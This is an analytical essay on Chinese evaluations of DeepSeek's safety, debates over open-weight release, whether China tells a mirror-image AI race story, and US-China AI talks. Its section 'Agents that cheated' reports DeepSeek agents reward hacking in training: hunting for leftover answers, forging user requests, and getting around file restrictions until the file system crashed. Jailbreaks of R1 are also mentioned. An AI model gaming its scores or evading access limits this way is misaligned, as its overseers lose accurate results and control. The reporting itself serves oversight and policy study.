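CAICT also tested for risks that Chinese evaluators often neglect. It says Chinese evaluations focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. A model could therefore do well in an official *anquan* test and still help a novice write an attack program.

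### Who heard about the results

Concordia publicised its own findings more widely. Late in 2025 it launched a platform that monitors 15 leading developers for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia reported in a summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, that the risk scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax had risen and then fallen over the previous year for the first three dangers. The scores of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low for all four. Only those two families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

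*People's Daily* and Xinhua's *Economic Information Daily* both covered the platform, according to Concordia. The party's main newspaper was thus willing to tell readers about a service that tracks the dangers of Chinese models as well as foreign ones. But the coverage may not have included any company's scores, so it is only weak evidence that readers learned anything bad about DeepSeek.

All three testers continued and expanded their work. The Shanghai laboratory published a follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), in February. CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, as AI Safety in China reported, and Concordia updated its platform. Officials who wanted to punish people for embarrassing DeepSeek would probably not have let all three continue. Officials could still have reprimanded someone privately, or an editor could have cut a sentence before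 publication, since neither would leave a public trace.

### What DeepSeek promised and published

DeepSeek signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, an industry pledge of December 2024, before it was famous (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). CAICT announced the commitments and was testing DeepSeek's models less than a year later.

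The signatories promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find severe dangers. They also promised to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to create structures within their companies responsible for safety. They committed to appropriate safety measures for open-source projects as well, which mattered particularly for DeepSeek.

Singer compares these promises with the Seoul Commitments, which Zhipu and leading Western companies signed in May 2024. The Seoul signatories agreed to define dangers they would not accept and to plan what to do if a model posed them. The Chinese promises put much less emphasis on such limits. DeepSeek could apparently keep its promises without deciding which dangers would lead it to withhold a model.

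In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a September 2025 *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks but had not published the results. They link such secrecy to Beijing's caution about information on AI risk, so DeepSeek may have kept quiet to satisfy officials rather than to protect its image.

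Outside China, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek an F overall, down from a D the previous winter, and another F for its safety frameworks. Because the reviewers worked largely from public information and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the overall grade is better evidence that the company is secretive than that it is careless.

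DeepSeek was more forthcoming in a revised version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company had added information about safety after comments from the journal's reviewers. It acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. It rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

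DeepSeek reported much better results when it combined R1 with an external filter. But people who download the weights do not have to use the filter, and the company conceded that further training could remove the safeguards inside the model. Its published tests mostly concerned harmful answers, so they do not replace the unpublished evaluation of frontier risks.

In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, appeared at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which China's internet regulator organises, alongside executives from the other "little dragons" of Hangzhou. Reuters reported that Chen was very positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. Chen expected AI to start threatening jobs within 5 to 10 years, and thought it might take over the rest of people's work within 10 to 20. Chen thought technology companies should act as society's defenders.

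Chen was talking about unemployment, not AI escaping human control, and one researcher's remarks are not company policy. But mass unemployment is a sensitive subject for a government that worries about social stability, and an employee of the national champion raised it at a state event ten months after the celebrations began. Chen's pessimism doesn't seem to have been part of the official message. Concordia notes that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

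### Agents that cheated

DeepSeek published its most candid account of misbehaviour by its own models in September 2026. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026), which Liang Wenfeng co-authored, describes the system in which the company trains its AI agents. Each agent attempts a task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and receives a score. A single unit of the system handles about three million sandboxes a day.

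*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on one of its newer models, states that the company frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking during training, which means trying to earn the score without doing the task. Agents searched system files for leftover answers, tried to forge requests from users, and looked on the network for finished solutions. After DeepSeek restricted their access to files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and did enough damage to cause the file system to shut down.

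The company responded by limiting which files and network connections an agent can use. If an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure, which should make the model less likely to do it again. These measures are more promising than telling agents to behave, because the Shanghai laboratory had found in its February follow-up that safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against problems such as reward hacking.

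Huang and colleagues concede that their restrictions address only part of the problem. They measured the system's speed and memory use, but not how much the restrictions reduced cheating, so outsiders can't judge how well the restrictions work. They present reward hacking mainly as an engineering problem that makes training results misleading and can break the machines.

Zeng Yi warned about this kind of behaviour on CCTV that month, when he discussed OpenAI's agents. DeepSeek's agents did far less damage, and Huang and colleagues report no break-in at another company. But the behaviour was similar enough that a Chinese broadcaster could have used it as a domestic example.

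On 23 September, 克雷西 (2026) covered the paper for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *DeepSeek新论文公开Agent训练！梁文锋署名*, with one section headed "Agents have learned to cheat". QbitAI also posted the article on ifeng, a popular news site. 克雷西 mostly admires DeepSeek's engineering, but ends by observing that the opponent the company has to guard against is the agent it is training.

If anything, 克雷西 made the story more alarming than DeepSeek had. Huang and colleagues list an agent that filled tens of gigabytes of storage as an example of an ordinary mistake. In the QbitAI version, the agent discovered that the system was recording its output and then flooded it. Repeating a company's own admissions is safer than making an independent accusation, and a technology outlet has a smaller audience than state television. Even so, people could read in Chinese that the national champion's agents cheat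 and that DeepSeek can't completely stop them.

### Whether to release the strongest models

DeepSeek's decision to give away its best models also drew scrutiny, and TC260 was not the only organization that saw risks in open release. Concordia put open weights on the agenda of its Shanghai forum in July 2026, and at the end of September it published an analysis of whether China could safely open-source its best models, as the archive of AI Safety in China shows.

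Supporters of open models had a good recent example in Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, to repair its security after the attack. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, some Chinese commentators contrasted this with OpenAI's recklessness and treated the attack as another case of dangerous American AI. Others focused on the threat such models pose and how Chinese organisations should respond. The repair is evidence that open models can help defenders, but CAICT's tests had shown that they can also help inexperienced attackers.

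The government wanted both openness and caution. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day the model led a coding ranking, ahead of Anthropic's best model. The day after the release, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source, but in the same speech he warned about AI's rapid progress. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that some limits may now be necessary, even though openness has suited both Beijing and the industry so far.

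Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. The inference is reasonable because officials could have stopped the companies and did not. But their inaction doesn't show that they had examined the models closely.

The celebrations of 2025 may have affected the decision not to ban the release of model weights more than they affected what critics could say. The free models that official media praised had put Chinese technology into use around the world, and a ban would have given up an advantage the state had spent more than a year advertising. No official has given this as a reason, though, and the commercial and diplomatic benefits would have been attractive even without national pride.

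Chinese policymakers seem to be looking for something between a ban on open-weight models and their unrestricted release. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that the government may introduce "tiered governance" to balance the models' risks against their benefits. In September Z.AI chose a staged release for its next model, GLM-5.3. When China introduced new export controls on AI the following month, AI Safety in China wrote that the controls did not mean the end of open weights.

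Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a stronger safeguard in a 2025 essay described by Concordia. Zhou rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later, and wanted the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the legal power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. For an open-weight model, the State Council would have to use that power before release, while the developer still had the only copy.

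## Whether China developed a mirror-image race narrative

Many Americans who want to build AI quickly argue that China will get there first if the United States slows down. Pride in DeepSeek may have led people in China to make the same argument about the United States. This would create a mirror-image race narrative, in which each country says it must race because the other is racing. Chinese commentators certainly compared their country with the United States in early 2025, but they could have enjoyed a rival's embarrassment without concluding that China needed to hurry.

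### From bombers to AI models

The idea of the mirror image comes from Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who published an article on Soviet-American relations in 1961. He had spoken Russian with people in the Soviet Union and noticed that they described America much as Americans described the Soviet Union. A psychology textbook from Macmillan defines mirror-image perceptions as views that opponents hold of each other, as when each side sees itself as ethical and peaceful and the other as evil and aggressive.

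*Enemy Images*, a teaching manual from Psychologists for Social Responsibility, explains how these views can feed an arms race. Each country expects the worst of the other and builds weapons it considers defensive. The other country sees those weapons as preparations to attack and builds more of its own, which leaves both in greater danger.

In 1956, for example, the head of the US Strategic Air Command, General Curtis LeMay, predicted that the Soviet Union would have twice as many long-range bombers as the United States by 1959. The United States never fell behind, and at times it led by as much as five to one. The manual suggests that the United States probably enlarged its fleet because of the false prediction. Boulding (1959), in *National images and international systems*, wrote more generally that "it is always the image, not the truth, that immediately determines behavior".

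The psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested a related bias in the 1960s. He gave students a list of things that both the United States and the Soviet Union had done, such as building rocket bases near the other's borders, but each version of the list named only one of the two countries. Students thought much less of the same actions when the list named the Soviet Union. Cheng recently found a similar effect in an experiment where people judged the same AI model under different national labels.

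Analysts also use "mirror-imaging" for the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks like one's own country. Baroch (1982), in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a Heritage Foundation report, criticised Americans for misunderstanding the Soviet Union in this way. Expecting to find a Chinese race narrative just because there is an American one could be the same mistake.

Four questions help to tell a race narrative from ordinary rivalry or pride:

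- Does the speaker name the other country as the one that is racing?
- Does the speaker quote the other side's words as proof?
- Does the speaker treat the finish as decisive, so that whoever arrives first keeps the advantage?
- Does the speaker reject restraint for that reason?

Rejecting restraint is the most important part of a race narrative, because it turns an opinion about a rival into a reason to develop AI faster. Vice-President Vance came close to rejecting restraint in Paris in February 2025, when he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.

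### A warning from before the celebration

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of China's seven most senior leaders, warned against an AI race at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He spoke one day after R1's release and six days before DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American store, so he can't have been responding to the celebrations. His speech is more useful as a baseline for what the leadership said about competition before DeepSeek became famous.

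China Daily (2025) reported that Ding was answering a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), an official English text from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, gives his reply. He said that disorderly competition between countries would turn into a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe accelerating without working brakes. He said China was developing AI mainly to modernise its economy and improve people's lives, and would not "engage in excessive international competition". He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in making rules, as it had for nuclear safety and biosecurity.

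Concordia AI found no earlier case of a Chinese leader applying "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to international rivalry in AI. Top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and when they did so in finance, the government tended to take concrete action as well. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) interpreted Ding's unspoken message as "China is not the US" on AI policy.

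Ding named no opponent and asked for restraint, so on its face his speech is the opposite of a race narrative. But he was speaking for China, which was short of advanced chips and so had more to gain from shared rules than from a contest that favours whoever has the most hardware. He also ruled out only "excessive" competition, without saying how much would be excessive.

Foreign listeners may not have believed him, and there is a Cold War precedent for that too. According to *Enemy Images*, the Soviet Union submitted a disarmament proposal in 1955 that was very similar to an earlier British and French one. James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, conceded that some of the wording was identical but said that words sometimes meant different things to the Soviet Union.

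The fear of falling behind also predated the celebrations. In December 2024, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia, the researcher listed developing more slowly than other countries as a danger, along with deepfakes and AI-driven cyberattacks, but did not treat this as a reason to neglect safety. The researcher rejected developing first and governing later, and proposed an international AI institution under the United Nations.

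### A story about a blockade

After R1, commentators in official media named the United States as an opponent. Ding Gang, a senior editor at *People's Daily*, made one of the fullest versions of this argument on 4 February in the Global Times article *What US should grasp from DeepSeek’s technological leap* (2025). He accused Washington of a "Cold War mentality" and of wrongly believing that it could halt China's technological progress and that a few dominant players still controlled the world's technology. He argued that Chinese companies could get around hardware limits with open-source software, good engineering and data from an enormous home market.

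Ding Gang took American reactions to DeepSeek as signs of anxiety. The Pentagon and NASA had blocked it, and a senator had proposed jail for people who downloaded it. He ended with a comparison to the board game Go, in which players try to surround each other's stones. He suggested that Washington was busy blocking an opponent who had "already taken control of the board yesterday".

Others made the same argument. Pan Helin, an expert with the industry ministry, presented DeepSeek as proof that China could follow its own path without relying on American chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's chips, so it did not show this. At a press conference in March 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said, "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough", according to GZERO Media. He compared Chinese science to Nezha, the hero of that winter's hit film, soaring into the heavens.

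All three men portray the United States as holding China back rather than running ahead of it. In their story, China wins by becoming self-reliant, so speed matters much less than it would in a story about a race, and China has no particular reason to skip a safety test.

The two can still lead to similar policies. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told GZERO that DeepSeek had persuaded Chinese policymakers "to push hard on tech advancement now". The government signalled more lending for innovation and planned a new national venture fund. But a weak economy would also have been a reason for that spending, and an outside analyst can't easily tell how much of it was due to DeepSeek.

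### Blaming American capital

The editors of *Beijing Cultural Review*, a magazine influential among Chinese intellectuals, went further and attacked the race narrative itself. ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* introduces a translation of their essay by Marianne Lu, a technology policy fellow at the American research organisation RAND. The editors argue that "monopolistic tech capital" in the United States has exaggerated the rivalry with China for its own benefit. They say investors such as Peter Thiel talk about competition to make themselves look important, then use that talk to press for export controls and less domestic regulation. In their view, this lets AI companies deploy new products quickly with little concern for society.

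The editors think DeepSeek matters for three reasons. It made a breakthrough with modest resources, which they take as strong evidence that technological progress doesn't depend on the amount of capital. Its open models let schools, hospitals and factories run AI cheaply on their own machines. It also forced big companies to reconsider a strategy based on intellectual property and money. The editors fear that automation will damage work, ethics and social ties, but they expect "collective action under socialism" to protect people.

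The editors finish with OpenAI, which in March 2025 lobbied the US government to promote "democratic AI" and ban what it called "authoritarian AI" from China. OpenAI was using the rivalry to ask for something it would profit from, which supports the editors' main argument better than their remarks about Thiel do.

DeepSeek fits the essay's argument poorly. Its founding money came from a hedge fund, a clear case of financial capital, and its huge funding rounds of 2026 suggest that the amount of capital did matter. American technology companies also did not all want export controls, which cost Nvidia sales in China. Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, finds some of the essay's comparisons "overly crude" and has argued elsewhere that Chinese thinkers misread American technology strategy.

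The editors say that a few Americans invented the race to make money, and they criticise the acceleration it is supposed to justify. They do not argue that China must race because America is racing. But they replace the contest between two countries to build the strongest model with another, in which a capitalist and a socialist path compete to show which can make AI compatible with society. They still treat each side as wholly good or bad, which is much closer to Bronfenbrenner's original mirror image than to a story about speed. OpenAI's division of AI into "democratic" and "authoritarian" kinds is the American counterpart.

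### How each country quoted the other

Chinese pride in DeepSeek grew with foreign praise. ChinaTalk noticed in January 2025 that Chinese coverage became more nationalistic after English-language reports described DeepSeek's performance and low cost. *China Daily* called it "a historical moment" for a Chinese model to pass ChatGPT in the United States. The timing of the surge in Weibo posts is consistent with pride growing in response to foreign praise.

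Two American descriptions of DeepSeek were widely repeated. President Trump called it a "wake-up call", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment" (Dunning 2025). Gulf News reported Andreessen's phrase next to Feng Ji's remark about national destiny, putting American alarm and Chinese pride in the same story. The day after the stock market fell, The New York Times' *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment* reported that people in China were talking of a "tipping point" in the technological rivalry and of Silicon Valley's "darkest hour".

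Chinese writers repeated foreign alarm even when they disapproved of it. Zhou's column in *China Daily* rejected the comparison with Sputnik as typical of the Western media's taste for drama, but then repeated Western claims that DeepSeek was an "earthquake" and had "shattered Western illusions of containing China". It added that these claims brought to mind China's new fighter aircraft. *Xinmin Weekly* described the worldwide AI race as stuck in an "arms race" over computing power. To show that DeepSeek had found a way out, it cited Alexandr Wang, the American founder of the data company Scale AI, as announcing a new era of efficiency.

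Shi Anbin and Zheng En, writing for the Chinese website of *Global Times*, quoted a German business magazine's statement that DeepSeek was part of "a geopolitical power struggle". They used it to introduce an argument that American control of chips and cloud services keeps poorer countries dependent.

The phrase "Sputnik moment" served different purposes in the United States and China. According to RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, President Eisenhower argued after the Sputnik launch that American leadership and security would be at risk if the gap with the Soviet Union persisted. An American who speaks of a Sputnik moment is therefore usually asking for action, while a Chinese newspaper that repeats the phrase is telling readers that Americans are impressed. Chinese outlets mostly cited American statements as proof of China's success, and seldom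 to show that America was racing dangerously ahead.

Some American analysts thought the celebration was planned. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS said in *DeepSeek: How China's 'AI heroes' overcame US curbs to stun Silicon Valley* that DeepSeek had deliberately released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration. He thought the Chinese government wanted that timing and wanted everyone to believe that export controls don't work. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* says that three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models before the Lunar New Year, and that the government probably orchestrated the releases.

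Allen could be right about what Beijing wanted people to think, because state media said so. But four laboratories facing a week-long holiday would have had good reason to hurry without orders. The Cold War psychologists would have expected observers to mistake a rival's separate decisions for a central plan.

Many Western writers, including those at CSIS and RUSI, rejected the comparison with Sputnik. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, wrote that the analogy revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. American alarm influenced Chinese pride more clearly than the reverse. Chinese pride probably did little to cause the alarm, since investors had Nvidia's falling share price and a free model they could test for themselves.

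### What defence analysts saw

Any Chinese writers who thought that the first country to finish the race would win for good would probably be in defence. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, and P.W. Singer, who writes books on war and technology, surveyed Chinese commentary for Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app—it's a strategic turning point*. Their main military source is Xu Bingjun, a researcher at two Beijing institutes, one of them state-affiliated. Xu called DeepSeek a "paradigm shift in military AI" because it performed well at low cost. He expected it to process battlefield data quickly, help commanders make decisions, guide drones and detect intrusions into military networks.

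Xu also claimed that DeepSeek's efficiency would let the armed forces train advanced systems on consumer-grade hardware. DeepSeek's small distilled models can run on such hardware, but the company trained V3 on data-centre chips. Graham and Singer warn that Chinese analysts may be overstating the shift in military power, because DeepSeek performed worse than some competing systems and a shortage of chips could limit its use. They add that each country's belief in DeepSeek's importance may matter as much as its actual importance.

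Xu was describing a technology as useful to the military, as armies do with most new technologies. In the passages Graham and Singer quote, he doesn't suggest that the first country to build a certain kind of AI would gain a permanent advantage, or that China should take fewer precautions. The "strategic turning point" in the headline is the Americans' summary of a few Chinese writers, several of whom were journalists or commentators with no say in defence policy. These quotations can't fully support Graham and Singer's inference about what "Beijing believes" about DeepSeek.

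Civilian writers also discussed leadership in AI without describing a finish line. In a column for the nationalist website Guancha, Xiong Jie and Sergio Amadeu argued that leadership matters because leaders profit first, influence international standards, attract further innovation, become safer from foreign threats and can steer technology towards their own social goals. These advantages accumulate, so arriving first would be valuable, but a country could also gain them gradually or lose them. Xiong and Amadeu also said that leadership had to mean more than building the most advanced technology. Zhou's column ends by approvingly quoting R1's answer to a user that technology's long march has "no finish line, only successive starting points".

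### Diffusion or superintelligence

Many observers think the Chinese state cares more about diffusion (spreading AI through the economy) than about being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Ding Xuexiang's account of why China develops AI and the ambitious adoption targets in the government's "AI+" plan both support this view. Official commentaries on DeepSeek praised its low cost and openness and mostly ignored AGI. If diffusion is what the leadership wants, it does not share a mirror-image race narrative, because a country trying to get AI into its factories does not lose everything when a rival trains a better model first.

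DeepSeek complicates this view, because state investors put money into a company whose founder is pursuing AGI. The investors may have had ordinary commercial motives, but China could end up with a laboratory racing towards AGI whether or not the country's leaders believe in such a race.

Another reply is that diffusion may not work. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that China is caught in a "vicious cycle" of weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation, and so can't lead an AI-based industrial revolution. A company that already makes more than it can sell has little reason to buy software that would help it make more. Hardly any buyers reordered the DeepSeek machines, which may be a small example of adoption without much use. But this reply is about whether China will succeed, so it leaves open what China is trying to do.

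Diffusion can also be competitive. Lü Benfu, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described American chip policy as an attempt to encircle China. He welcomed other countries' use of DeepSeek because it would influence the path and standards of AI worldwide. Countries that build on Chinese models may also buy Chinese cloud services and accept Chinese technical rules. In that case, developers compete for users, and speed still matters, but a developer gains little from a model its customers can't trust.

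China's lack of advanced chips makes the state's motives especially hard to read, because leaders who wanted to race for superintelligence but lacked the hardware might talk about diffusion in the same way as leaders who did not want to race. Better evidence would come from what Chinese laboratories do if they get enough computing power, and from whether the state directs that power to a few enormous training runs or to services for ordinary businesses.

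The five speakers below give a fair idea of the range of opinion in the first months of 2025. None of them gives all the answers a race narrative requires.

| | Names the United States as the opponent | Uses foreign words or reactions as proof | Treats the finish as decisive | Rejects restraint because of a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang | No | No | No | No, he asks for rules |
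| Ding Gang, *People's Daily* editor | Yes, for blocking China | Yes | No | No |
| Zhou, *China Daily* | Yes, for containing China | Yes | No, there is "no finish line" | No |
| Xu Bingjun, military researcher, as quoted | No | No | No, he sees a military advantage | No |
| *Beijing Cultural Review*, as summarised | Yes, its technology capital | Yes | No | No, it criticises acceleration |

Private opinions may differ. An official who thought that China had to win at any cost would have had little reason to say so to foreigners, and a newspaper might not have printed it. Rivalry with America was a prominent theme in Weibo posts, but the studies of those posts did not examine whether users wanted Chinese companies to take more risks.

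### The distillation dispute

In September 2026, American agencies challenged the story of DeepSeek's independence. They accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distilling a model means training another model on its answers.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was a common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards and of seeking "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. The spokesperson also warned that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext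 to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reported the statement under a photograph of DeepSeek's logo.

The ministry's defence of distillation as normal leaves it unclear whether the six companies had done what the Americans described. The charge of double standards is also weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone build on it, including by distilling it, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing ones.

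The foreign ministry was milder on the same day. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the American reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Mao credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and said the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together more. Her mention of self-reliance shows why the accusation was sensitive, since DeepSeek's success would be weaker proof of what China can do alone if it had learned a lot from American models.

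Neither ministry argued that China had to speed up because of the United States, and the commerce ministry used its statement to offer talks on the risks of AI. Other officials came closer to a race narrative that month. The foreign ministry rejected American calls to slow AI down, but it argued that the fears were exaggerated, not that China had to win. In his September essay, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, treated a rival's progress as a reason to build, as a race narrative does, but he also asked for closer monitoring of AI.

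### Openness as foreign policy

By 2026 China was using the openness that official media had admired in DeepSeek to win friends abroad. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik*, which treats the company as an example of Xi Jinping's diplomacy, blames the West for the idea of a race. It says Western analysts call any Chinese breakthrough a Sputnik moment because the phrase "justifies zero-sum bloc confrontation". China, it says, offers poorer countries free models for farming, teaching and small businesses. The article repeats the official denial that China seeks dominance, but it also portrays China as generous and the West as selfish.

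Three days later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent, Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and help ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Wang Yi signed for China, and UN secretary-general António Guterres attended. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

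AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States did not join, and none of the European founders it lists belongs to the European Union. The organisation promises to uphold the UN Charter, but China Economic Review, drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. That description is hard to reconcile with Ding Xuexiang's call in Davos for the UN to play the central role, which *Beyond Sputnik* had just repeated.

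Brazil and Indonesia have their own reasons to want cheap AI and a say in its rules, so it would be unfair to treat the organisation's founders as a Chinese bloc. But the organisation does show that China is competing for influence over AI even while it denies that AI is a race. Looking responsible helps China compete, which gives it a reason to keep talking about safety.

China also restricts what it shares. It put some recommendation algorithms under export control in 2020, during the American attempt to force a sale of TikTok, and in October 2026 it introduced new controls on AI. The government presents AI as a public good for all humanity, but it also decides which parts of it foreigners can have, much as Washington does with chips. The reported limits on foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff, in early 2025, had a similar purpose.

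Export controls are poor evidence of a race narrative, because a country might adopt them to win a race, to respond to another country's controls, or to have something to bargain with. They are better evidence of the guarded kind of techno-nationalism, which DeepSeek's free models had seemed to contradict.

### Talks in Washington

Despite the dispute over distillation, the two governments held their first AI dialogue later that September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced afterwards that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and would open a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set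 up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The two governments used different names for the talks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name does not necessarily mean that the countries were negotiating over who would build superintelligence first. The Chinese statement uses the term "AI" but is otherwise almost identical to the American one (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

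*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissals of fears that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's remark that the technology must develop under human control. Xi used the visit to agree to talks, although a Chinese leader who wanted to justify racing could have cited Trump's attitude as proof that America would never slow down.

The agreement is good evidence that neither government thinks competition rules out all cooperation, but it does not limit what either country may build. Similarly, the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 helped them communicate in a crisis, but the Soviet Union kept enlarging its nuclear arsenal for more than 20 years afterward.
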